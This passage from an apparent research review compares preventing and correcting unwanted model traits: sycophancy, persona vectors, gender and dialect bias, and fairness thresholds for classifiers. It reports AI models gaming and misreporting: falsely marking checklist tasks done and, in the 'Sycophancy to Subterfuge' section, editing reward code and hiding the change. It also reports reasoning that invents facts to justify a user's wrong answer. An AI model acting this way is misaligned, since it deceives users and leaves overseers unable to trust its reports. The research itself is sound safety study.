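| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
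| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as they were at the end of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning based on automatically checked answers.

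The tests gave different results for the earlier stages. On the advice test, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the end of pretraining and the end of supervised fine-tuning. On the pushback test, the models did worst right after pretraining. They may have changed their answers for reasons other than deference to the user, since models without chat training often write malformed answers.

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each final model's activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers that don't. They measured how far samples of training data pushed the activations in that direction. Supervised fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three model families. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family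 were fine-tuning datasets. Those datasets tended to contain named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. The preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, which gives some support to the older explanation.

The direction for sycophancy seems to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the directions for sycophancy and other traits through the pretraining of two open models. According to Yang and colleagues, the directions are largely in place by early mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller set of better data.

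Preference training could still be the original source of the sycophancy. Frontier models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the small models may have picked up sycophancy from them. The new results also do not contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because sycophancy can be well established before preference training and still get much worse when a developer adds a reward that favors agreement.

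If the same holds for larger models, developers who clean only their preference data will leave most of the sycophancy in place. Returning to the version from just before preference training wouldn't help much either. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the pretraining and fine-tuning data, but they did not test this by training a model on cleaned data. SmolLM3's score on the pushback test fell by about 11 points in the stages after supervised fine-tuning, so their results also don't show that sycophancy resists correction once a model has it.

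### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Developers can use the same vector to prevent a trait or to correct it later. *Inoculation Adapters* and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describe how to compute a persona vector.

1. Write pairs of instructions, one asking the model to show the trait and one asking it not to, and collect its answers under both. *Inoculation Adapters* uses five pairs.
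2. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Discard incoherent answers and those that didn't follow the instruction.
3. At a chosen layer $\ell$, average the activations over all the words of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{trait}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{no trait}}.$$

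To correct a finished model, the developer subtracts the vector $v_\ell$ from the activations $h_\ell$ while the model generates text, replacing them with $h_\ell - \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In preventive steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, using $h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, and stops adding it once training ends.

Adding a sycophancy vector during training to prevent sycophancy follows the same reasoning as inoculation prompting. The vector already makes the model sycophantic, so the model has little left to learn from sycophantic examples.

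Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two uses on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trait was hallucination, or stating made-up information as fact. They suspected that learning unfamiliar facts could make a model more willing to assert things it doesn't know, so they trained it on 1,000 facts newer than its original training data. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%.

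Both uses of the vector could bring hallucination down to its original level. But subtracting it after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding it during training left accuracy at 79% and barely changed the MMLU score.

This is unusually direct evidence for prevention, because both methods used the same model, facts and vector and reduced the trait equally. But it covers only one kind of late correction, subtracting a vector, which disturbs every answer the model writes, including the correct ones. Further training might be more selective. For sycophancy, the follow-up tested only preventive steering. Using it while fine-tuning the model on harmless medical data reduced the sycophancy score to about zero, again with little effect on MMLU.

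In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by fine-tuning three models on data that strongly taught sycophancy. Without steering, sycophancy scores reached 89% to 100%. With preventive steering at the highest strength tested, the scores were still 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

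Subtracting the vector brought both traits below 6% in every model. But Tang and colleagues subtracted it from the original models, which had never trained on the bad data, so these figures can't show which use of the vector works better.

The main question was whether preventive steering changes how models respond to harmful requests, and for sycophancy the effects were mixed. As steering increased to its highest strength, the success rate of one set of attacks on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with another set of unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, two sets of attacks succeeded no more often than before, but compliance with the other unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

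The hallucination vector had much larger effects, mostly making the models safer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, although hallucination itself remained at 77.3%. Some of the safety gain may have come from restoring refusals, which fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have badly weakened. General knowledge scores changed by no more than 2.1 points as the strength increased, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes in safety. Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the smaller shifts could be chance.

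### Correcting a finished model

Late corrections can greatly reduce some kinds of sycophancy. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a probe to find the neurons that best predicted sycophantic answers in two Gemma-2 models. They then fine-tuned only these, about 3% of the neurons in the models' feedforward blocks, on neutral answers to questions that contained a user's false belief.

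In the 2-billion-parameter model, agreement with the user fell from 91.3% to 50.0% on questions about language research and from 90.4% to 50.2% on philosophy. A score of about 50% could mean that the model ignored the user's opinion or that it was guessing. But agreement on political questions rose from 50.2% to 79.6%. An older method, which fine-tunes the whole model on synthetic examples, kept the political score at 49.1% but lowered the philosophy score only to 79.7%.

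Steering toward a different character can also work. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a vector built to reduce sycophancy with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, which other researchers had computed without any data on sycophancy. On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. In Gemma, the skeptic vector lowered agreement with the user by 9.6 percentage points from about 60%, which brought it close to neutral.

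The Qwen result is less convincing because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether the steered model had become contrarian. With the skeptic or judge vector, Qwen still gave correct facts in response to all 16 claims they tried, half true and half false. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model would still change its answer when it should.

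### Overlap with useful updating

A model should change its answer when a user supplies good evidence, so a fix for sycophancy can't simply stop it from changing its answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that accepting a user's false claim is this useful ability taken too far. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions the models had already answered correctly, then added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models often accepted the claim even when it didn't come from the user, and more often when it came from an expert or a textbook.

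The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answers. This made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that models agree mainly to win the user's approval. Approval may still explain how they learned to give users' claims so much weight.

The least sycophantic models were also the least likely to accept suggestions from a reliable source. When half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions that discouraged agreeing with the user also made the models less likely to accept reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user.

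To find out whether the two behaviors depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues deleted weights from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If $L$ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$-w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

A large positive value means deleting the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers averaged this value over 512 sycophantic answers and excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, about one in every ten million, to zero.

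After the deletion, the share of answers to new questions that changed under user pressure fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Deleting random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The targeted deletion left the models' general abilities close to normal, but it also made them less responsive to reliable sources that were right. The table shows how much the deletion weakened a claim's effect, measured by the shift in the log-odds of the answer the claim supported.

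| Claim | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer | 35% weaker | 42% weaker |
| Reliable source suggests the right answer | 53% weaker | 25% weaker |

In Llama, the correction reduced useful updating more than it reduced the sycophancy it targeted. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. By comparison, repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviors share many, but not all, of their most important weights. A more selective correction may therefore be possible.

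Preventing sycophancy early would be difficult for a similar reason. Developers can't keep a model from learning to revise its answers, because it needs that ability to use a document or a user's correction. They would have to teach it which claims to trust. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is different, because developers can leave it out of training with little loss to the model's other abilities.

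Correcting one kind of sycophancy may also leave other kinds in place. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that accepting false claims shares a mechanism with giving too much praise or excusing a user's bad conduct.

### Reasoning that hides sycophancy

Developers can also ask a model to reason in writing before it answers, which doesn't change its weights. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six older models by adding a wrong suggestion to each question, either as the user's own guess or as the view of a Stanford professor.

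Reasoning before answering usually reduced sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a correct answer for the user's suggestion 38.3% of the time when it answered directly and 8.2% when it reasoned first. With the professor's suggestion, the rate fell from 83.9% to 20.7%. But reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates, from 8.1% to 17.2% with the user's suggestion and from 16.0% to 25.1% with the professor's.

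When a model still followed the prompt's suggestion, its reasoning often made the answer look justified. On questions of opinion, it listed the advantages of the suggested view and left out the drawbacks. On factual questions, it sometimes included a calculation error or an invented fact that supported the suggestion. More often, the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the model then abruptly chose the suggested one. A careful reader could catch that inconsistency, but there were few other signs. The text's length, vocabulary and emotional tone were much the same as without a suggestion.

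Reasoning makes sycophancy less common but can make the remaining cases harder to recognize, because a page of plausible argument for a wrong answer could remove doubts that a bare "yes" might leave.

### From sycophancy to reward tampering

Sycophancy can also lead a model to worse behavior. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude 2 models in a series of situations where the model could earn reward without doing what people wanted. At first, it could tell people what they wanted to hear. Later, it could mark tasks on a checklist as done without doing them. In the final situation, which was used only as a test, it could edit the code that calculated its reward and then hide the change.

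Training on the simpler tricks made the more serious ones more common. The podcast host recalled that the rate of false checklists rose from zero to more than 40%. Reward tampering remained rare. Models that had gone through all the earlier stages edited the code and covered it up in 5 of 10,000 trials, while models without that training never did so in about 100,000 trials.

The researchers then took a model that had been through every stage and trained it to behave well in the early situations, as a developer might after discovering sycophancy late. This roughly halved some of the more serious behaviors but did not eliminate them. Five cases in 10,000 are too few to show precisely how well the correction worked on reward tampering.

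The host suggested that more corrective training, or a combination of methods, might work better, and Hubinger agreed that this was a reasonable reading. The sleeper agents were harder to correct than the team had expected, but here the bad behavior spread less than they had feared, and correcting its source helped somewhat.

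## Social bias in language models

Social bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how it describes or treats groups of people, such as linking nursing with women or crime with Black people. Like sycophancy, it can develop without anyone intending it, because the model learns from news articles and web pages that contain the same associations. Researchers were correcting it in word embeddings, a simpler technology, years before chatbots became common.

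### Projecting gender out of word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors capture relationships, so subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that vectors trained on Google News also contained the analogy in the paper's title. They generated 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and asked ten people to rate each analogy. For 29 of the analogies, at least half the raters saw a stereotype.

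Their correction treats gender as a direction in the space of vectors.

1. Take ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". Subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and find the direction $g$ that best accounts for the ten differences.
2. For each word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", remove the part of its vector $w$ that lies along $g$, then restore the vector to length 1:

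$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\left\|w - (w \cdot g)\,g\right\|}.$$

3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

The researchers measured direct bias as the average overlap between neutral words and $g$, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations before the correction. Step 2 makes $w' \cdot g$ exactly zero for every neutral word. This guarantees a perfect score on the measure, so the score can't be used to tell whether the bias survives in some other form.

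Bolukbasi and colleagues described indirect bias, in which two gender-neutral words are close partly because both lean toward the same gender. For example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After the correction, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations furthest toward "softball", but "bookkeeper" stayed.

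Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of this indirect bias remained. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort the corrected vectors for those words into two groups without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 leaning words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. They repeated both tests on GN-GloVe, a second set of vectors whose developers had tried to prevent the bias by pushing gender information into the last number of each vector during training, so that users could discard it. The table shows the accuracy on both tests, where guessing would give about 50%.

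| Correction | Test | Ordinary vectors | Corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Grouping | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| After training (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | Classification | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| During training (GN-GloVe) | Grouping | 100% | 85.6% |
| During training (GN-GloVe) | Classification | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The old groupings survived because removing one direction out of 300 leaves most words about as close to each other as before. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens résumés could learn to favor one of these groupings over another without using a gendered word.

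This is one of the clearest cases of a correction passing its own test but leaving hidden traces of bias. It is weaker evidence that late correction is worse than prevention, since GN-GloVe intervened during training and left traces too. Both methods relied on the same narrow definition of bias, which mattered more than when they intervened. The tests that found these traces also lacked a control, such as vectors trained on text without stereotypes. The female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the male-leaning ones included "teammates" and "rookie". An algorithm could separate many of these words by subject matter alone, so even unbiased vectors might score well above 50%.

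### Prejudice against a dialect

Language models can state biased views openly, and their developers train them not to. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for bias that this training might have missed. They adapted a method from research on people, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. Any difference in judgments must come from the accent.

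The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, each with a translation into standardized American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of various traits as the next word. If $a_i$ is a text in the dialect, $s_i$ its translation and $v$ the prompt, the association of a trait $x$ with the dialect is

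$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid v(a_i))}{p(x \mid v(s_i))}.$$

A positive value means that the model links the trait more with African American English. The prompts never mention race.

The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When prompts named African Americans openly, GPT-4's top associations included "passionate" and "intelligent". When prompts used African American English without mentioning race, its top associations included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Across the models, the covert associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that earlier experiments had recorded in people. These associations also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardized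 English.

To estimate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the models' top associations from -2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average for open associations, which the models produced when prompts named African Americans, rose from -0.22 to 1.05. The average for covert associations, which were about speakers of the dialect, went from -1.15 to -1.03, which was not a significant change. The two models may differ in other ways, and the comparison used too few measurements to rule out a small effect. Still, feedback clearly improved the open associations, with no comparable improvement in the covert ones. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less open prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

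### Measuring covert bias before and after training

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training the models themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, using three methods of learning from preferences: DPO, the related ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. They used Hofmann and colleagues' method to measure dialect associations before and after training.

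The original model linked both very favorable and very unfavorable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standardized English. All three methods left this pattern largely in place. Training for three times as long didn't change it much either, nor did using two other preference datasets. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which DPO also barely changed.

In Llama, DPO raised the traits' association with the dialect by 0.175 on average in the tests with matched texts. The increases varied little between traits (standard deviation 0.031), so the model's ranking of the traits would have stayed much the same. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 100,000 instructions and answers, DPO changed the associations by only 0.053. They conclude that this fine-tuning makes the biases more rigid, though DPO may simply change an already fine-tuned model less in every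 respect.

They also translated 74,806 of the preference examples into African American English, to test whether the models had seen too little of the dialect. Training on these again raised the traits' association with the dialect by similar amounts. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had much more extensive training, came closest to treating all traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them more with standardized English, a new imbalance.

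The experiment shows that general training in harmlessness doesn't remove dialect prejudice as a side effect. It provides less evidence about whether dialect prejudice resists correction, because none of the preference data was designed to correct it. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also that they trained only small sets of add-on weights.

### When training makes a model less aware of race

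In one case, safety training seems to have made a hidden bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts just asked it to pair the words. Safety training cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

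The researchers suspected that the trained model was reading "black" and "white" as colors, so that nothing set off its training about race. To check, they used smaller, 8-billion-parameter versions of the same models. They copied the activations for these words from the pairing prompts into a separate question, which asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or color. They then measured how the copied activations changed the probability of each answer:

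$$r = \Delta P(\text{color}) - \Delta P(\text{race}).$$

The score was 0.188 for the trained model and -0.022 for the base model, so only the trained model leaned clearly toward color. The trained model's score barely changed, at 0.189, when the prompt stated that the words were colors. It fell to -0.345 when the prompt used names that suggest a race, such as DeShawn and Jake. The trained model could still represent race, but it did so only when the prompt made race obvious.

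Sun and colleagues therefore tried making the model more aware of race. They fine-tuned the smaller model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about racial groups. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, and explicit bias fell too. Changing only the early layers worked just as well on the pairings and did less damage. The model then failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of questions on a separate bias test, compared with about 17% when the researchers changed the late layers or all of them. These results suggest that deleting the concept of race, the more obvious remedy, would have backfired. Models pretrained only on safe pages had a similar weakness with harmful requests.

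The pairings may not express a racial stereotype. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. But black also connotes guilt and menace in English, and a model that treats the word as a color might be repeating that association. The results with names support this interpretation. When the pairing prompts used names instead of colors, the 70-billion-parameter model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, leaning slightly against the stereotype.

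### Nine kinds of bias in seven tasks

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven recent models on about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion and accent. In one example, a model declines to choose whether a Brahmin, from a high Hindu caste, or a Chamar, from a low one, should lead a temple committee, but it picks the Brahmin when asked to fill in the blank in a sentence about a person considered "pure and sacred". The seven tasks ranged from direct decisions like the first to indirect ones like the second. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice, with 0.5 as neutral.

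The study shows that a model's apparent bias depends heavily on the task. Its figures don't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that models resist stereotypes when a prompt is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it isn't. The average stereotype score was 0.98 for open decisions and 0.82 for completing sentences. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the open decisions but made the stereotyped choice in all the others, while its score for completing sentences was only 0.57. That 0.57 is less reliable, because GPT-5.4-mini judged every model's completions, including its own. The study didn't test any model before and after safety training, so it doesn't show that such training caused the differences.

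In the paper's fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 8.7% of prompts that attached a negative description to a caste, but only 1.0% of those that attached a positive one. For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always made the stereotyped choice in both cases. A model that won't call one caste polluted but will call another pure still expresses much the same ranking. Developers probably trained these models to avoid insults and gave less thought to compliments.

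Models also scored worse on some kinds of bias that researchers have rarely measured. They averaged 0.73 on caste bias, which has one published benchmark by the team's count, and 0.61 on racial bias, which has seven (higher is worse). But they scored 0.65 on both gender bias, which has eight benchmarks, and bias about countries, which has one.

### Hidden residue or a separate behavior

Hofmann and colleagues describe feedback training as teaching models to mask their racism, which implies that a single prejudice remains behind more polite answers. The same measurements also fit a simpler explanation, in which describing a racial group and judging someone's dialect are separate behaviors, and developers corrected only the one they were testing for. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers filter and train against open racism but had no measures against the covert kind. In that case, the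 correction worked on the behavior it targeted but was incomplete.

The word embeddings are the best evidence that bias can remain hidden after correction, because a classifier could still recover the gender associations that the correction targeted. The Llama experiments are evidence against this explanation, because implicit bias rose after safety training, whereas leftover bias would have stayed the same. Implicit bias then fell by more than half after just 431 examples that targeted it.

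Further experiments could separate the two explanations for dialect prejudice. Researchers could train a model directly against it using some traits and dialect features, then test the model on others. A large and lasting improvement would suggest that earlier training failed because it had not targeted this prejudice. They could also disable the internal features that a model uses when a prompt names a racial group. If its judgments of dialect speakers also improved, the open and covert forms would share a source, and feedback training would have blocked only the open form.

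A relearning test like Deeb and Roger's would show most directly whether the corrections hid stereotypes or removed them. Researchers could fine-tune the corrected model on a few openly racist statements and see whether it learns other stereotypes faster than a model pretrained without them. None of these studies measured relearning speed, so they show that covert bias persists but not whether the corrections hid anything.

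### Balancing the training text

One way to prevent gender bias is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each gendered sentence with the genders swapped. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests this on small language models pretrained from scratch. The swapped sentences made the training text about 59% larger. Bias grew steadily in ordinary pretraining, but the balanced text largely prevented this. Models trained on the balanced text learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up when trained for longer. A control that repeated the same number of randomly chosen sentences slowed learning just as much and reduced bias only slightly, so the benefit came from the balance, not the extra text. The results were consistent across runs with different random starting conditions.

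Developers can also use this technique on a finished model, by fine-tuning it on swapped sentences. Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, point out that this can make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, because simple swaps may produce sentences that people would rarely write. They had a large language model add realistic context to the swapped sentences, and fine-tuning on the result reduced gender bias without that loss. Swapped text can therefore reduce bias early or late in training, though two separate studies can't show which timing works better.

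### Whether early fixes survive later training

Many organizations fine-tune a pretrained model for a specific task, such as sorting job applications. If the pretrained model's bias carries over to the fine-tuned versions, correcting it once before release would protect everyone who builds on the model. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older language model, to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

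Before fine-tuning, the researchers reduced the model's bias by subtracting a bias direction from its word vectors, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done. This lowered the measured bias in the pretrained model but hardly affected the fine-tuned classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography originally used "he" as one whose biography used "she", even though the researchers had removed the pronouns from the text.

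Most of the bias probably came from the biographies used for fine-tuning. When the team trained classifiers from random weights, with no pretraining, these treated the occupations in almost the same way as the fine-tuned ones, with a correlation of 0.93. Given what Gonen and Goldberg found, the subtraction may also have left some hidden bias that came back during fine-tuning. Preventing bias in pretraining would not have helped much here, because the classifiers would have learned it again from the biographies.

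Cleaning only the second dataset didn't work either. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation made almost no difference to the pretrained model. In the toxicity task, even after the team removed every comment that mentioned certain identity groups, the pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because its web training data had included the word as an insult. Only the models without pretraining lost their original pattern of bias, and only when the team removed all the mentions. Since the bias could come from either stage of training, preventing it required addressing both.

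Other studies give more reason to correct the pretrained model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a model on one task with an added objective to reduce bias, then fine-tuning it on another task without that objective. Some of the reduction in bias remained after fine-tuning. Unlike subtracting a direction, training with the added objective changes how the whole network processes text, which may be why the reduction lasted better.

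People now often adapt a model by writing a prompt, which adds no new training data. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, on deciding which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often a model chose that occupation for male and for female pronouns. They measured this first from the model's raw predictions of the next words and then from its answers to prompts. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. Prompts designed to reduce bias didn't do so consistently.

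A high correlation means that the same occupations show bias in the same direction, but the bias can still get weaker. In Llama 3 70B, a plain prompt cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%. The researchers also didn't test whether correcting a pretrained model improves its prompted answers, so their case for early correction rests on correlation. Early correction plausibly still matters more when people only prompt a model, because no later dataset can reintroduce the bias. An organization that fine-tunes a model has to check its own data and test the finished classifier. If the classifier is still biased, the organization can adjust the score at which each group is accepted.

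## Fairness corrections to a classifier's decisions

An organization can correct a classifier's decisions late, by adjusting the score at which it accepts people from each group. In the largest comparison so far, this worked at least as well as measures taken earlier. These classifiers are usually much simpler than language models. They take facts about a person, such as income and debts, and produce a score, often an estimated probability that the person will repay a loan or finish a course. The organization accepts everyone who scores above a chosen threshold. The results can differ between racial groups even if the classifier never receives anyone's race, because other facts, such as the languages someone speaks at home, can reveal it.

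Researchers sort fairness methods by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data. One such method, reweighing, gives some examples more weight to loosen the link between group and outcome. In a test on census data, *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports that it reduced most measures of disparity at little cost in accuracy. In-processing changes the training itself. As Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) explain in *Where to Intervene?*, it either sets a limit on unfairness or adds a penalty for it, so that training minimizes

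$$\mathcal{L}(h;D) + \lambda\,\Omega(h),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error of the classifier $h$ on the data $D$, $\Omega$ measures unfairness and $\lambda$ sets how much unfairness counts. Pre-processing and in-processing are forms of prevention. Post-processing is late correction, because it leaves the finished model alone and changes only how the organization turns scores into decisions.

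### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The standard post-processing method comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who also defined what it should achieve. Let $Y=1$ if a person is qualified, for example because they would repay the loan. Let $\hat Y=1$ if the organization accepts them, and let $G$ be their group. Equal opportunity requires qualified people to have the same chance of acceptance in any two groups $a$ and $b$:

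$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G=b).$$

This probability is the true positive rate. Equalized odds also requires the groups to have the same false positive rate, which is the chance that an unqualified person gets accepted. A perfect classifier satisfies both definitions, but it can fail demographic parity, an older standard that requires the organization to accept the same share of each group regardless of how many people in it are qualified.

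To achieve equal opportunity, the organization sets a separate score threshold for each group. It chooses the thresholds using past cases with known scores, groups and outcomes. After that, it needs only each new applicant's score and group to make a decision.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. The organization starts with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, then lowers group B's to 0.4.

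| | Group A at 0.5 | Group B at 0.5 | Group B at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 75% | 72.5% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 86% | 70% |

Qualified applicants now have the same chance in both groups, so the correction achieves equal opportunity. It lowers accuracy in group B by 2.5 percentage points and doesn't achieve equalized odds, because the false positive rates now differ. The scores haven't changed, so restoring the old threshold will bring back the old disparity.

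Equalized odds is harder to reach, because a single threshold per group may never make both rates match. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. In the example, the organization could keep group B's threshold at 0.5 and run a lottery in group A, accepting 26 of every 35 applicants who score above 0.5 and 1 of every 35 who score below it. On average, group A would then have 60 qualified and 10 unqualified acceptances, the same as group B. This would lower group A's accuracy from 85% to 75% without making anyone in group B better off.

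Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds classifies everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify. They argue that the organization should bear the resulting cost because it can pay for better data and the people it misjudges can't. They estimate the cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A lender with one threshold for all races would make 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black people who would repay a loan would find it much harder to get one than white people who would repay. Equal opportunity would keep 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

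### A case where late correction fails

Hardt and colleagues also proved that correcting a good enough score loses little compared with the best possible fair classifier. Let $R^*$ be the ideal score, the true probability that a person is qualified given everything known about them, and let $\hat R$ be the score the organization has. If $Y^*$ is the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds and $\ell$ is the cost of an error, there is a corrected classifier $\hat Y$ with

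$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat Y, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*, Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\, d_K(\hat R, R^*).$$

The distance $d_K$ compares the share of people each score puts above a threshold. It is the largest difference between those shares at any threshold, among the qualified or unqualified members of any group. If $d_K$ is at most one percentage point, the corrected classifier's error rate is at most about 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair classifier.

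The guarantee is weak when the score is far from ideal. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly the correction can then fail. In the paper's example, half of all people are qualified, and the classifier receives two binary inputs for each person, their group $G$ and one other feature $X$. Group matches the outcome $Y$ with probability $1-\epsilon$, and the feature does so with probability $1-2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, group matches the outcome 95% of the time and the feature 90%.

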